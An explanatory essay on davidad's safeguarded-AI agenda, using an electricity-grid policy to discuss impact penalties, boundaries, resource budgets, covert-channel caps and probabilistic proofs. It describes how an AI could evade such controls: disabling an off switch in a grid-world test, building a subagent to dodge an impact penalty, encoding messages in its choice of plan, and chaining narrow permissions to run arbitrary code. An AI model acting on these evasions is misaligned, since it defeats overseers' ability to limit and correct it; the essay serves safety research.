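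A cap of 98% also suits ordinary tasks better than catastrophes. The list gives "did a catastrophe occur, or not?" as an example of a yes-or-no measure. If the cap applied to that measure, a policy would gain nothing by reducing the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. It makes more sense to cap the task score and limit the chance of catastrophe much more strictly in a separate specification, as in the thesis's formula.

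### Why people's choices need to be uncertain

A penalty for divergence can encourage the control it is supposed to prevent. According to the list, a policy would by default take over irrelevant parts of the world to make sure they follow the expected course.

Suppose the model predicts with 95% confidence that a factory's owner will close it for the week. If the baseline is the single most likely future, in which the factory is closed, a policy that leaves the owner alone has a 5% chance of diverging from it, while a policy that cuts off the factory's electricity never does. A penalty for diverging from the baseline therefore favours cutting off the electricity.

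davidad's remedy comes from *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of decisions that plans for the worst member of a credal set. The model allows for either choice by the owner and looks for the largest divergence that could result. If the policy leaves the owner alone, the factory does whatever it would have done without the AI, so the divergence is zero either way. If the policy cuts off the electricity and the owner would have opened the factory, the divergence is large. Leaving the owner alone is now the better plan.

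This works only if the comparison holds the owner's choice fixed, as the thesis's formula holds ω fixed. The list doesn't make this explicit, and it doesn't include a way to measure divergence when the task itself affects people. If the policy raises the evening price of electricity and the owner closes the factory as a result, somebody has to decide whether the closure counts as interference or as an ordinary response to a price.

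### Earlier measures of impact

Researchers had already spent several years trying to turn "don't change too much" into a formula. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Let R(s, x) be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. The penalty is

average over all states x of max(0, R(baseline, x) − R(current, x))

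For example, a robot might be in a room with five places to stand and one vase. There are ten states, since the robot can be in any of the five places and the vase can be whole or broken. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all ten. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only five, so the penalty is 5/10. Walking across the room adds no penalty because the robot can walk back.

The experiments, in small grid worlds, showed that the choice of baseline strongly affects the robot's behaviour. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer while the robot crosses the room. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. In another, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. If the baseline is a world where the robot never acted, the vase is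 broken in the baseline, so the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to be smashed, which is called *offsetting*.

Krakovna and colleagues avoided both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the robot has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back would count as damage. But this stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to undo its earlier side effects. If a grid policy opens a circuit breaker, doing nothing from then on leaves the breaker open, so the policy incurs no further penalty for failing to close it.

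davidad's recipe measures divergence from a world in which the AI never acts, so it is exposed to offsetting. A patient whom the grid policy saves from a blackout is a divergence from the baseline, and the patient's death would remove it. Knightian uncertainty about human decisions doesn't obviously help, because survival isn't a decision. The thesis's formula doesn't count this death either, as the example of the patient saved at noon showed.

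Relative reachability also leaves gains in power unpenalised, since it counts only losses. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli addressed this in 2019 with *attainable utility preservation*. They give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty = average over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

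Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal i as well as possible. Suppose a grid policy could score 10 on one extra goal and 6 on another if it did nothing, but 14 and 9 if it seized spare capacity. The penalty for seizing the capacity is the average change, (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. Relative reachability would give a penalty of zero, because the policy hasn't lost anything.

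In one small test world, an agent could disable its off switch to keep running and reach its goal. The agent with relative reachability disabled the switch, while the agent with attainable utility preservation let itself be switched off. A 2020 study by Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and one careless move can destroy a large pattern. A single random extra goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects while still completing its task.

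Stuart Armstrong found a loophole in 2020. The penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can build a second agent to do the disruptive work and limit its own abilities to keep the measurement steady. Both measures also require estimating what the agent could do in situations it has never faced. They are useful evidence about how a penalty can go wrong, but their success in a grid world gives little assurance that they would work on an electricity network.

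### Boundaries

For effects on people, davidad wants something closer to a right than a measure of change. He uses the idea of a *boundary*, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch had developed in a series of essays. Davidad explains in his comments that a boundary divides up a simplified model of causes and effects, not physical space.

The boundary between a person and the outside world can be described by comparing two simplified models. In the sealed model, the outside world affects the person only through the usual channels, such as the senses, and the person affects the outside world only through action. The open model divides the world into the same parts but allows any influence between them. Both should predict ordinary life about equally well. An AI *pierces* the boundary if it makes the sealed model's predictions worse, relative to those of the best open model, than they would have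 been without the AI.

Suppose both models are wrong 10% of the time about what a resident does next. The grid policy raises the price, and the resident turns down the heating. The resident saw the price and made a choice, so both models are still wrong 10% of the time and the policy hasn't pierced a boundary. If the policy instead causes a power surge that gives the resident an electric shock, the sealed model may be wrong 70% of the time and the open model only 15%. The 55-percentage-point gap shows that something has reached the resident by a route the sealed model leaves out.

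davidad applied the definition to a series of cases, and his answers show what it would protect.

| Action | Does it pierce a boundary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | Probably not | It reaches people through their senses |
| A sound that causes physical damage | Yes | The damage isn't a change in mental state |
| Using concrete to block someone's way to nearby streets | Probably | People can normally walk there |
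| Adding concrete around someone already imprisoned | No | The person's position is no harder to predict than before |
| Offering resources | Probably not | People keep their usual control over whether to accept |
| Exploiting a habit that the AI didn't create | No | The habit is already part of the model |
| Advertising | Maybe | Familiar methods fit the model, but unprecedented stimuli would not |

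The prisoner example shows that boundaries share a weakness with the thesis's formula. Both protect people from being treated worse by the AI than they would have been anyway, so they give less protection to someone whose situation is already bad. Boundaries also don't keep anyone alive, so davidad's specification needs a few positive tasks as well, such as supplying clean water.

He calls advertising a weak point of the concept and wants further criteria for psychological harm. One option is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people. Less capable AI systems in an isolated environment would check each proposed action and reject any that a person could read as a meaningful message. Another option is to define deception and forbid it, but this requires modelling people's minds as sets of beliefs about the world, which he admits isn't fully accurate.

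The ban on messages would be easier to apply to a policy that only charges batteries than to one that sets electricity prices. Charging batteries doesn't require communicating with anyone, but setting prices sends millions of people a signal every evening, and the signal works by changing what they do.

A commenter on the August 2023 list couldn't find a full mathematical description of boundaries and doubted that the mathematics would be finished in time. davidad said this was basically correct. He described the architecture as a research agenda, with a story about how its results would fit together, and gave it only about a 30% chance of working in time.

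### Butterfly effects

Another commenter on the list asked how davidad would define divergence at all. To accomplish anything, an AI has to do many things with *butterfly effects*, small changes that grow into large, unpredictable ones. The specification must allow these and still forbid the AI from, say, spreading propaganda. A third commenter suggested that propaganda might be unnecessary, and that a plan with a time limit is less likely to involve changing people's values, but conceded that this didn't directly answer the question.

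The objection applies fully to the thesis's formula. Suppose a region averages one serious road accident a day. The grid policy delays a battery's charging, a light flickers, and somebody leaves home a few seconds late. Soon thousands of cars are in slightly different places. There are no more accidents than before, but they happen to different people. If the accidents are completely reshuffled, the chance that a given day has at least one new victim is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. So in about 63,000 of 100,000 scenarios, somebody is harmed who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing. The limit allows fewer than 10, so every policy that does anything would fail, however careful it was.

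The modellers can avoid this by deciding what the AI is able to influence. If the world model treats road accidents as part of ω, they happen to the same people in both runs and cancel out. Dalrymple points in this direction in the later edition of the thesis, saying that specifications should focus on harm that might come from within the system itself. This is reasonable for a grid, and engineers already decide which effects to include when they assess a plant's safety. But a policy that cuts power to a street also switches off the traffic lights. The modellers have to include the accidents that follow while leaving out the effects of the few seconds' delay, and the formula doesn't determine where to draw that line.

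Running an AI for only a short time helps with butterfly effects that take weeks to grow, such as changes in the weather, but doesn't help much with traffic, which an AI could change within an hour.

davidad's most promising answer is the objective he proposed against lock-in, which compares the futures under the policy with those in which the goal happens to be met. He calls it FEEF, short for the free energy of the expected future.

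Suppose a new factory opens in 60% of the futures without blackouts. If a policy prevents blackouts and doesn't interfere with investors, the chance of a factory is still 60%, so the policy's divergence is zero, even if butterfly effects change which futures have the factory. If a policy bans factories, the chance falls to 0%, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure, is log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.3 bits. A policy can also change who has road accidents without adding to the divergence, as long as each person's risk stays the same.

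This objective also removes the incentive for offsetting. Patients survive in the futures where the goal is met, so a policy has no reason to undo their rescue.

Comparing distributions can't distinguish an accident the AI caused from one that would have happened anyway. A policy that prevented ten accidents and caused ten similar ones, spread over the same people, would show no divergence. The thesis's formula would detect the ten accidents the policy caused, but using it brings back the problem of butterfly effects. Under davidad's Knightian uncertainty, the owner's choice also has no probability, so there is no single figure of 60% to compare with. Somebody would have to extend the objective to credal sets and show that it still behaves well.

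### Paralysis

In the discussion of the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, davidad called paralysis, in which the AI system does nothing, the most likely failure. He seems fairly comfortable with this. His agenda aims to avoid the worst outcomes before seeking the best ones, and a plan that ends with no deployment is at least not a disaster. He also thinks people can specify some valuable tasks without causing paralysis. His example is robots that install solar panels and may talk to people only through a highly structured script. He concedes that such tasks may not be enough to end the acute risk period.

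Paralysis can also come from disagreement. When stakeholders bargain over a policy, davidad wants only plans that leave nobody worse off than they would be without superintelligence. A commenter on the August 2023 list imagined two fanatics, each outraged by any improvement in the lives of heretics. They define heretics differently, so that everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. Any plan that helps anybody would then be worse in the view of at least one fanatic, so these two people could block every plan. The obvious fix is to count only what happens in each person's own life. This seems right to me in spirit, but it is a moral decision about which preferences matter, and people would have to make it before the bargaining began.

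For narrow tasks, these problems look manageable. Grid engineers can agree on a list of harms, trace the main ways a controller could cause them, and accept that the list is incomplete. The model for a top-level policy meant to change the world on a large scale has no clear boundary, because the policy affects almost everything people care about. davidad's answers don't yet explain how to write a meaningful limit that such a policy could satisfy.

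Paralysis can also be harmful once people have invested in a system. If no useful policy passes, the operator can widen the limit, lower λ or remove a route to harm from the world model. Some of these changes will correct a specification that was too strict. But an operator who wants the AI running before winter has a reason to assume that the specification is too strict whenever a policy fails, and the checker will also accept a certificate for the looser specification.

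## How is a limit on resources written down?

A cap on resources should be easier to write than a limit on side effects, because a grid operator can measure how much electricity, money or computing power a policy uses without first defining harm. But davidad and ARIA have written little about such a cap. davidad's 2022 post, his August 2023 list and Ammann's 2026 thesis don't set a maximum for the energy, money, computing power or materials a deployed policy may use.

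*A list of core AI safety problems* describes the limit in more general terms. In it, davidad wants people to take only plans that "solve bounded tasks for finite time horizons" from the isolated AI. The list also includes a cap on computing power, but this is a worldwide threshold meant to stop other developers from deploying an unsafe superintelligence first.

Drexler comes closest to a resource budget with his time and budget constraints on tasks, and he suggests giving a planning model its budget along with its goal. A commenter on Drexler's essay objected that developers could put the same constraints on a single agent that plans and acts for itself. That is true, but Drexler's arrangement also has separate systems that evaluate the plan and monitor the work, so tracking the spending isn't left to the agent that does it.

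In the ARIA theses, resource use appears mainly among the possible applications. Dalrymple lists reducing the energy that mobile-phone transmitters consume. Ammann lists "worst-case execution-time bounds", which are proofs that a program always finishes within a stated time. Such a bound caps processor use, but she doesn't make it a condition for deploying a policy.

### Five limits besides time

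Kolly and Segerie would ideally add five other limits to the time limit, and they describe each in a single line. The examples here apply these limits to the grid.

A *spatial* limit keeps a policy within one part of the environment, such as the batteries in a single district. A *role* limit keeps it at one level of abstraction. For example, the regional policy can decide how much reserve power each district holds, but it can't open a particular circuit breaker. A checker can test much of this by going through the list of instructions the policy can send.

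The *complexity* limit leaves detailed perception and movement to smaller roles. Suppose a drone inspects a power line with a million-pixel camera. A task policy processes the images, and the top-level policy receives only "clear" or "blocked". Kolly and Segerie expect the top-level policy to need few sensors, if any, because it mostly writes specifications and receives reports of success or failure. Having few sensors should also make the policy easier to verify, since a proof has to cover every possible input.

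To limit *influence*, the operator deploys several policies that must agree before anything happens. If three policies each independently make a certain mistake once in 1,000 decisions, all three make it together once in a billion. But policies trained in the same world model share its errors. If one situation in 10,000 misleads all three, they make the mistake together 100,000 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Requiring agreement also takes more hardware. A commenter on Drexler's essay estimated that his approach, with its many cross-checks between AI models, would need 10 to 20 times as much.

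The *ambition* limit protects existing boundaries. Under it, the grid policy could buy electricity that a factory offers for sale, but it couldn't take over the factory's generator. This limit is probably the hardest of the five to check, because the mathematics of boundaries is unfinished.

A policy could satisfy all five limits and still buy all the spare power in its district. To prevent that, someone has to cap how much power it can buy and track how much it has bought.

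### Adding the budget to the state

Dalrymple's general form of guarantee bounds the probability of a condition, which could be a budget limit, for example that the policy has used no more than 50 units of a resource. Formal methods have a standard way to express this, although applying it here is a reconstruction.

A world model of the grid doesn't normally record what the policy has already spent. The engineers therefore add the remaining budget b to the state s. When the policy takes action a and the grid moves to state s′, the model subtracts the cost c:

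(s, b) → (s′, b − c(s, a, s′))

The specification then limits the chance of overspending before the deadline T:

For every model P in the credal set, P(b < 0 at some time before T) ≤ p

In a comment on the August 2023 list, davidad says that a proposed policy should come with a proof that it satisfies a specification in probabilistic linear temporal logic (pLTL), a language for statements about what happens over time. In pLTL, the requirement is that b is always at least zero until T, with probability at least 1 − p.

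A checker can calculate the risk by working backwards from the deadline, as with the finite-horizon Bellman equation. Let V(t, s, b) be the highest probability of overspending that the credal set allows from time t onwards. V is 1 as soon as b falls below zero, and it is 0 if the policy reaches the deadline without overspending. At earlier times,

V(t, s, b) = max over P of [average under P of V(t + 1, s′, b − c)]

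The maximum is over models because the policy's choices are already fixed.

Suppose the grid policy has two evenings left and 30 units to spend on reserve power. An ordinary evening costs 10 units and a cold one costs 25. The engineers agree only that each evening has between a 1% and a 2% chance of being cold. If the first evening is ordinary, the policy has 20 units left and overspends only if the second is cold, which has at most a 2% chance of happening. If the first evening is cold, the policy has 5 units left and is certain to overspend. The highest overall risk is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 4%, so the policy fails if the limit p is 3%.

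A second policy reads its remaining budget and hands over to the backup controller when it has only 5 units left. It overspends only if an ordinary evening is followed by a cold one. The worst case is a 1% chance of cold on the first evening and a 2% chance on the second. The chance of overspending is then 0.99 × 0.02, or 1.98%, so the policy passes. This is slightly worse than the result if the chance of cold is the same on both evenings, so the checker has to choose the worst model separately at each step.

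Handing over takes resources too. If a safe handover takes 4 units out of a budget of 50, the policy should use at most 46 on everything else. The limit on harm has to apply alongside the budget, because otherwise a policy could save resources by leaving a hospital without power.

Some resources, such as control of a battery, can be returned without being used up, so the checker has to compare the policy's holdings with the cap at every step. A single check at midnight would miss a policy that controlled 80% of the region's batteries at six o'clock and released them by eleven.

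Keeping count of the resources used makes the proof larger. If the grid model has a million states and the budget has 1,000 possible levels, the combined model can have a billion states. Separate budgets for energy, money and computing power, with 1,000 levels each, would multiply the original number of states by a billion. The engineers can use coarser levels and round every amount up, so that the policy never uses more than the model records. But rounding up 24 hourly amounts by as much as one unit each could waste almost half of a 50-unit budget.

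### Average spending and spending in each run

Researchers in reinforcement learning often cap average spending instead. They use a *constrained Markov decision process*, which looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays within a limit d:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of a resource used, and raises the penalty until average use falls below the limit. This is convenient because the policy can often do well without tracking how much it has already used. The method suits an electricity bill, where a cheap day can make up for an expensive one.

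A cap on average spending is much less suitable for preventing a policy from gathering power. Suppose a policy spends 40.4 units in 99% of runs and 1,000 units in the other 1%. Its average is 0.99 × 40.4 + 0.01 × 1,000, or just under 50, so it meets an average cap of 50. But in 1% of runs it spends twenty times the cap, and it may be buying up the whole reserve market.

The table compares this policy with two others. The first test caps average resource use at 50 units. The second allows at most a 0.1% chance that a run uses more than 50 units.

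| Spending | Average | Meets the average cap? | Chance of exceeding 50 | Meets the cap on each run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 in every run | 45 | Yes | 0% | Yes |
| 40.4 in 99% of runs, 1,000 in 1% | 50 | Yes | 1% | No |
| 49 in 99.95% of runs, 10,000 in 0.05% | 54 | No | 0.05% | Yes |

The policy in the last row meets the cap on each run because that test depends only on how often a policy overspends, not on how much. The operator could add a second, higher cap with a much smaller permitted probability of exceeding it, for example at most a 1 in a million chance of spending more than 100.

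The average does limit how likely a single run is to use far more. If resource use can't be negative, then by Markov's inequality the probability of using at least x is no more than the average divided by x. An average of 50 units therefore allows up to a 5% chance of using 1,000 or more. This guarantee is weak, because to show from the average alone that at most 1 run in 10,000 uses 100 units or more, the operator would have to hold the average down to 0.01 units.

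### Information as a resource

Information can be a resource too, and the cap on plan complexity in the August 2023 list limits how much of it can leave the isolated computer. The aim is to leave no room for "extra superintelligence-sized messages". Suppose a copy of the AI is a terabyte and the operator limits each plan to a megabyte. A plan is then a million times too small to hold the copy, but it could still hold about a million characters of text. It is therefore much easier to prevent the AI from copying itself out than to prevent it from sending a message to an employee.

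In a comment, davidad describes a series of stricter measures. The simplest is to require a proof that the plan is the only one that satisfies the specification, so that the AI can't send a message through its choice of plan.

Often several plans differ only in form. A list of ten instructions that can be carried out in any order has 3,628,800 possible orders, so the choice of order can encode almost 22 bits. Sorting the list alphabetically leaves only one order, which can't encode anything. Where sorting is difficult, davidad would hide the plan from its users and let them ask only questions such as "next action please". The users would first have to prove that equivalent plans give the same answer to each question.

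Most real tasks have many acceptable plans that lead to different behaviour, so davidad would next prove an upper limit on the number of such plans. An AI choosing among N distinct options can send at most log₂ N bits. Davidad's suggested ceiling of 2 bits a day is enough for one choice among four options. The engineers could treat this ceiling as another budget and subtract log₂ N from it at each decision.

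For a power grid, 2 bits a day is very little. If the policy chooses between two equally acceptable battery settings every quarter of an hour, it can send 96 bits a day, 48 times the suggested ceiling. To stay within the ceiling, the designers would have to add rules that settle nearly all of these choices in advance.

davidad's last measure is for tasks where that isn't possible. The policy would choose among acceptable behaviours using certified random numbers, and a verifier would bound how far its choices depart from the centre of all correct behaviour. In the simplest case, the centre gives every acceptable plan the same probability. With the 1,024 equally good substation layouts from the earlier example, an AI that chooses evenly among them sends nothing. If it chooses only from a particular half, it can send 1 bit, and if it always picks one particular layout, it can send the full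 10. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives these figures.

davidad hopes to achieve this with *GFlowNets*, or generative flow networks, which learn to sample solutions in proportion to their scores instead of always looking for the best one. He expects them to favour simple solutions as well. He admits that he hasn't worked out all the details, and the method has a price. If the specification accepts mediocre plans along with good ones, choosing evenly among them gives up performance. The designers can tighten the specification until only good plans pass, but they need to know in advance how good a plan can be.

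The random numbers have to come from a source the AI can't influence. One possible source is drand, a public service that publishes verifiable random numbers. In the 2022 post, davidad suggests using it for a different step, the bargaining between stakeholders.

The information a policy collects is also a resource. davidad warns that AI systems could scheme together more easily if powerful internal models could study patterns across many conversations, remember them for a long time and intervene in individual conversations. He suggests using privacy-preserving methods such as those in Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models. The grid operator could give the policy each district's total demand instead of readings from each home, because home readings would show when people are out. The operator could also erase the policy's memory at the end of each run, keeping only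 the records the next policy needs.

### What a budget misses

A policy can get around its budget by having others use resources on its behalf. If the top-level policy creates 100 task policies and each may use 50 units, together they can use 5,000. The simplest remedy is to subtract each task policy's allowance from the budget of the policy that created it, but this doesn't cover outsiders. A grid policy might persuade a neighbouring operator to buy extra reserve power, or trade with an agent that has no deadline, and none of the resources they used would count against its budget.

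A commenter on Drexler's essay saw another problem, an "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget" within the organisation, even if each agent is mostly well-behaved. If the operator gave more money to whichever task policy predicted the highest costs, training on the results would favour policies that exaggerate. The operator could avoid this by fixing each policy's allowance before training and rewarding only what the policy achieves within it.

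The model can also leave out some costs. Suppose the budget covers the price of electricity but not wear on the batteries. A policy that spends 45 units on electricity and causes 20 units of wear would meet a cap of 50, even though its true cost is 65. In *Bounded AI might be viable* (March 2025), Mateusz proposes AI systems whose effects stay within a chosen domain. He recommends stricter limits on what happens outside the domain because people usually have less control there. Setting such limits requires a good understanding of the domain, so he rules out using the approach to automate AI safety research as a whole, though he thinks it might work for subtasks that people can check.

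Guaranteeing people a minimum level of resources could prevent some harms that a limit on the policy's own resource use would miss. In the comments on the 2022 post, davidad suggests that the specification should ensure everyone has enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. A grid policy would fail this requirement if it stayed within its own budget but made electricity too expensive for some residents to heat their homes.

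The most serious gap in resource limits is that some actions use few resources but have very large effects. Opening a circuit breaker uses almost no energy and can cut off a town. Mateusz gives the example of an AI laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs and tests them. It could start a reaction that damages the equipment, or produce a drug that turns out to be disastrous, and a cap on the laboratory's spending would prevent neither. He suggests that a trustworthy person or a non-AI system assess every experiment before it begins.

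The designers could instead deduct from the budget according to an action's effects, so that opening the breaker uses one unit for every home it cuts off. The budget then limits side effects, and it has the same difficulties as the penalty for diverging from the do-nothing baseline. For the grid, it may be simpler to forbid the policy from opening certain breakers.

Mateusz would also limit what the AI is able to do. A system for drug research, for example, doesn't need knowledge of politics or society, which could help it manipulate people. davidad's list doesn't limit the underlying AI's abilities, but the two approaches are compatible because he expects the AI in the box to produce "a much smaller policy network" for deployment. Developers could keep abilities out of that network even if the AI that designed it has them. They would still have to check the whole deployed system, because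 Mateusz points out that a model can gain abilities when developers connect it to other software.

### Caps on current AI agents

Developers already put simple budgets on language-model agents, commonly capping the tokens, tool calls, time or money an agent can use in one run. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, let developers set a maximum number of turns, after which the run stopped with an error. Permission lists resemble the spatial and role limits. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, let users specify which commands it could run freely, which needed approval and which it could never run.

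Software outside the model enforces these caps, so they don't depend on the model's cooperation. An instruction alone is unreliable, as Biyani and colleagues found when they told models to stop because their token budget was nearly gone.

A simple program can enforce a cap. Before each action, it estimates the most the action could use and blocks the action if that exceeds the remaining budget, b. If the estimates are right and the agent has no other way to use the resource, b never falls below zero, whatever the model does. An engineer could prove this about a short program without analysing the neural network. For a resource that software can meter, a run-time cap may therefore give stronger assurance than a proof about the policy.

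When several agents share a budget, the program has to set aside the units for one request before it considers the next. If 10 units remain and two agents each request 8, a program that checks both requests before subtracting either will approve both, and the agents will exceed the budget by 6.

The main weakness of a run-time cap is that it can stop an agent at a bad moment. An agent that runs out of tokens while moving a database may leave half the records in each place, and a grid policy that runs out of budget during a storm may leave several lines switched off. Verification before deployment can require the policy to keep enough in reserve to finish safely. Dalrymple also allows the two approaches to be combined, with the deployed system containing a verifier fast enough to check decisions as they arise. He recommends this particularly where proving every case in advance would take an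 exponential amount of computation.

A different weakness of permission lists is that users mostly write them by judgement, without a formal model of what each command can lead to. Mateusz suggests adding more checks to a computer assistant as its work becomes riskier, with few for routine jobs such as tidying folders. But the risk of a command can depend on what the agent did before it. An agent allowed to edit files and run tests can write any program into a test file and then run it. Each permission looks narrow, but together they let the agent do almost anything the user's account can do.

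## How is a policy proved to stay within its limits?

A proof that a policy stays within its limits has to cover whole runs, unlike a permission list, which covers one command at a time. davidad wants untrusted AI systems to search for such proofs and a small program to check them.

### Why the prover can be untrusted

The idea comes from *certifying algorithms*, which Dalrymple describes as programs that give an answer together with enough extra information for a very simple program to confirm it. Suppose a computer reports that 8,051 isn't prime. A person checking this from scratch would have to try one possible factor after another. If the computer adds that 8,051 = 83 × 97, a single multiplication confirms the answer, whether the computer found the factors by a careful search or a lucky guess.

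The checker could have a bug, so *A list of core AI safety problems* calls for developers to verify the checker as well. davidad says people can verify this kind of software by hand in Lean, where a person writes the steps of a proof and Lean confirms each one, so there is no need for an endless series of checkers. People still have to trust Lean's small core and the hardware it runs on.

davidad expects most certificates to look quite different from textbook mathematics. He thinks the architecture will need a new certificate language that lets an AI combine several kinds of argument. Some steps would divide the possibilities into regions, and others would use a neural network as part of the proof.

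In case full proofs turn out to be infeasible, Dalrymple also allows a weaker certificate, the record of a randomised calculation. The checker confirms that the calculation followed its rules and that the random numbers came from a public source, so an AI can't choose convenient ones. But the certificate shows only that the method eventually converges on the right answer, or that its result is probably close.

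### Dividing the states into cells

A grid's frequency and load vary continuously, so a realistic model has infinitely many states. An *interval Markov decision process* replaces them with a finite number of cells and gives each move between cells a minimum and maximum probability. These intervals define a credal set for each cell.

To build one for a neural policy, the prover first finds every instruction the network could give from anywhere inside a cell. It can do this by passing ranges of numbers, instead of single numbers, through the network layer by layer. It then uses the world model to find where the grid could go next, and records the lowest and highest probability of landing in each cell.

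The intervals have to cover every point in the cell, so they usually allow some behaviour that never happens. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a method for systems whose equations are unknown, if engineers know a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour changes between nearby states. Because the method is conservative, it can add transitions that never appear in the data.

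Suppose a prover divides the grid's states into three cells and gets these probabilities for the next hour. (The figures in the worked examples are illustrative.)

| Cell now | Normal next | Strained next | Blackout next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The rest | 1% to 2% | 0% to 0.01% |
| Strained | 60% to 80% | The rest | 0.5% to 1% |

The prover works backwards from the deadline T, as it does for a resource budget. Let V(t, i) be the highest possible probability of a blackout between time t and T, starting in cell i. V is always 1 for the blackout cell. For the other cells, it is 0 at the deadline and, at earlier times,

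V(t, i) = max over allowed probabilities P of [sum over cells j of P(i → j) × V(t + 1, j)]

With one hour left, the worst case is 0.01% from the normal cell and 1% from the strained cell. With two hours left, the prover gives as much probability as the intervals allow to the worst next cell, then to the next worst, and leaves the remainder for the best. From the normal cell, this gives

0.0001 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.9799 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0004

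Repeating the calculation for 24 hours gives a bound of 0.94% for a day that starts in the normal cell. If the world model is right, the real risk can't be higher, because the real probabilities always lie within the intervals.

The policy still fails, since the operator's limit is 0.03%. Either the policy is dangerous or the cells are too coarse. The strained cell includes both a grid slightly short of reserve power and one close to collapse, and the 1% has to cover both. The prover can split this cell in two and try again.

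### How risk builds up during a run

Suppose the chance of failure at each step is between 0.0001 and 0.0005, whatever happened earlier. The risk adds up over the steps of a run, as it does over a series of renewals.

| Steps | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99.3% |
| No time limit | 100% | 100% |

A policy like this is certain to fail eventually, so a useful guarantee about it has to have a deadline.

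Now suppose the prover can show only that the risk at each step is at most 0.0005. The figures for the highest risk stay the same, even though the policy might never fail. The whole 0.0005 could come from cells that are too coarse, and the proof would still add it at every step.

According to *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022), methods based on cells apply to runs of a fixed length because the approximation error accumulates. A longer run therefore needs more cells. If the excess risk per step is proportional to the width of a cell, a run ten times as long needs cells a tenth as wide, which is 100 times as many cells for a system with two state variables and a million times as many for a system with six.

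### A score that tends to fall

A *reach-avoid supermartingale* can avoid this problem because it doesn't count steps. Žikelić and colleagues define it as a continuous function V that gives a number to every state x. Some states are the target, which the policy is supposed to reach, and some are unsafe. V proves that the policy reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p, if it meets four conditions:

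- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1 / (1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1 / (1 − p), the average value of V after the next step is lower than V(x) by at least ε, a fixed number above zero.

V behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, can't go into debt and plays only games that lose money on average. The gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who planned to stop at £100 would end up with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in such games. In the same way, V has at most a 1 − p chance of ever reaching 1 / (1 − p).

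V also can't decrease by ε per step forever, because it would fall below zero. The system must therefore eventually reach either the target or a state where V is at least 1 / (1 − p). The chance of reaching such a state is at most 1 − p, so the system reaches the target safely with probability at least p.

For example, suppose a power station fails and leaves the grid one unit short of reserve power. Each minute, the shortage falls by one unit with probability 0.8 and grows by one unit with probability 0.2. The target is no shortage, and a shortage of six units is unsafe. Let V be 1 for a shortage of one unit and double with each further unit, so that it reaches 32 in the unsafe state. With no shortage, V is 0.5. From a shortage of three units, where V is 4, its average after the next minute is

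0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2

V also falls by a fifth on average from each of the other shortages, so the chance of reaching the unsafe state before the shortage ends is at most 1/32, or about 3.1%.

A different V gives a better bound for the same policy. If V triples with each unit of shortage, it still falls on average, for instance from 9 to 7.8 when the shortage is three units. V reaches 243 in the unsafe state, so the bound drops to 0.4%, compared with an exact risk of 0.07%. An AI that is good at finding V can therefore prove a stronger guarantee without changing the policy, though never a bound below the exact risk.

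### When does the guarantee need no deadline?

The bound for the shortage holds however long the recovery takes, but it covers the policy only until the shortage ends. Another power station failure next week would create a new risk.

To prove that a policy stays safe forever, the prover can remove the target and set ε to 0. V then must not rise on average from any state where V is below the threshold. Žikelić and colleagues note that this makes V a *stochastic barrier function*, an older kind of certificate.

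A useful V of this kind exists only if the risk of failure doesn't keep recurring. For example, a proof can cover a battery for an unlimited time if its charge returns towards half after each disturbance and no disturbance is large enough to carry it out of its safe range. But if every state carries at least a 0.0001 chance of failure at each step, the system is certain to fail eventually, so no useful V exists. This is true of a grid that is always exposed to severe storms.

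A deadline helps with such a grid because it lets the prover accept a weaker condition. Suppose V starts at 1 or less, is at least λ in every unsafe state, and may rise by up to c on average at each step. Then

P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ (1 + c × T) / λ

This is like giving the gambler an average gift of c before each game. With λ = 1,000 and c = 0.1, the bound is 0.34% for 24 steps and about 10% for 1,000 steps. From 9,990 steps onwards, the bound is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

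A deadline therefore makes a guarantee possible for a system that faces continuing risk, and it lets the prover use coarser cells. But it doesn't reduce the number of state variables, which is the main obstacle in large systems, and the prover still has to cover every relevant state at each step. It also doesn't reduce the risk over a year if people keep renewing the policy. A deadline can also add some work, because a timed policy may behave differently as its deadline approaches. A proof for 24 hourly steps therefore has to cover the policy's behaviour at each hour.

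The proof may not need a deadline if the policy brings the system safely to rest. People could still want a deadline to prevent lock-in or to correct a mistake.

### Finding a certificate for a neural network

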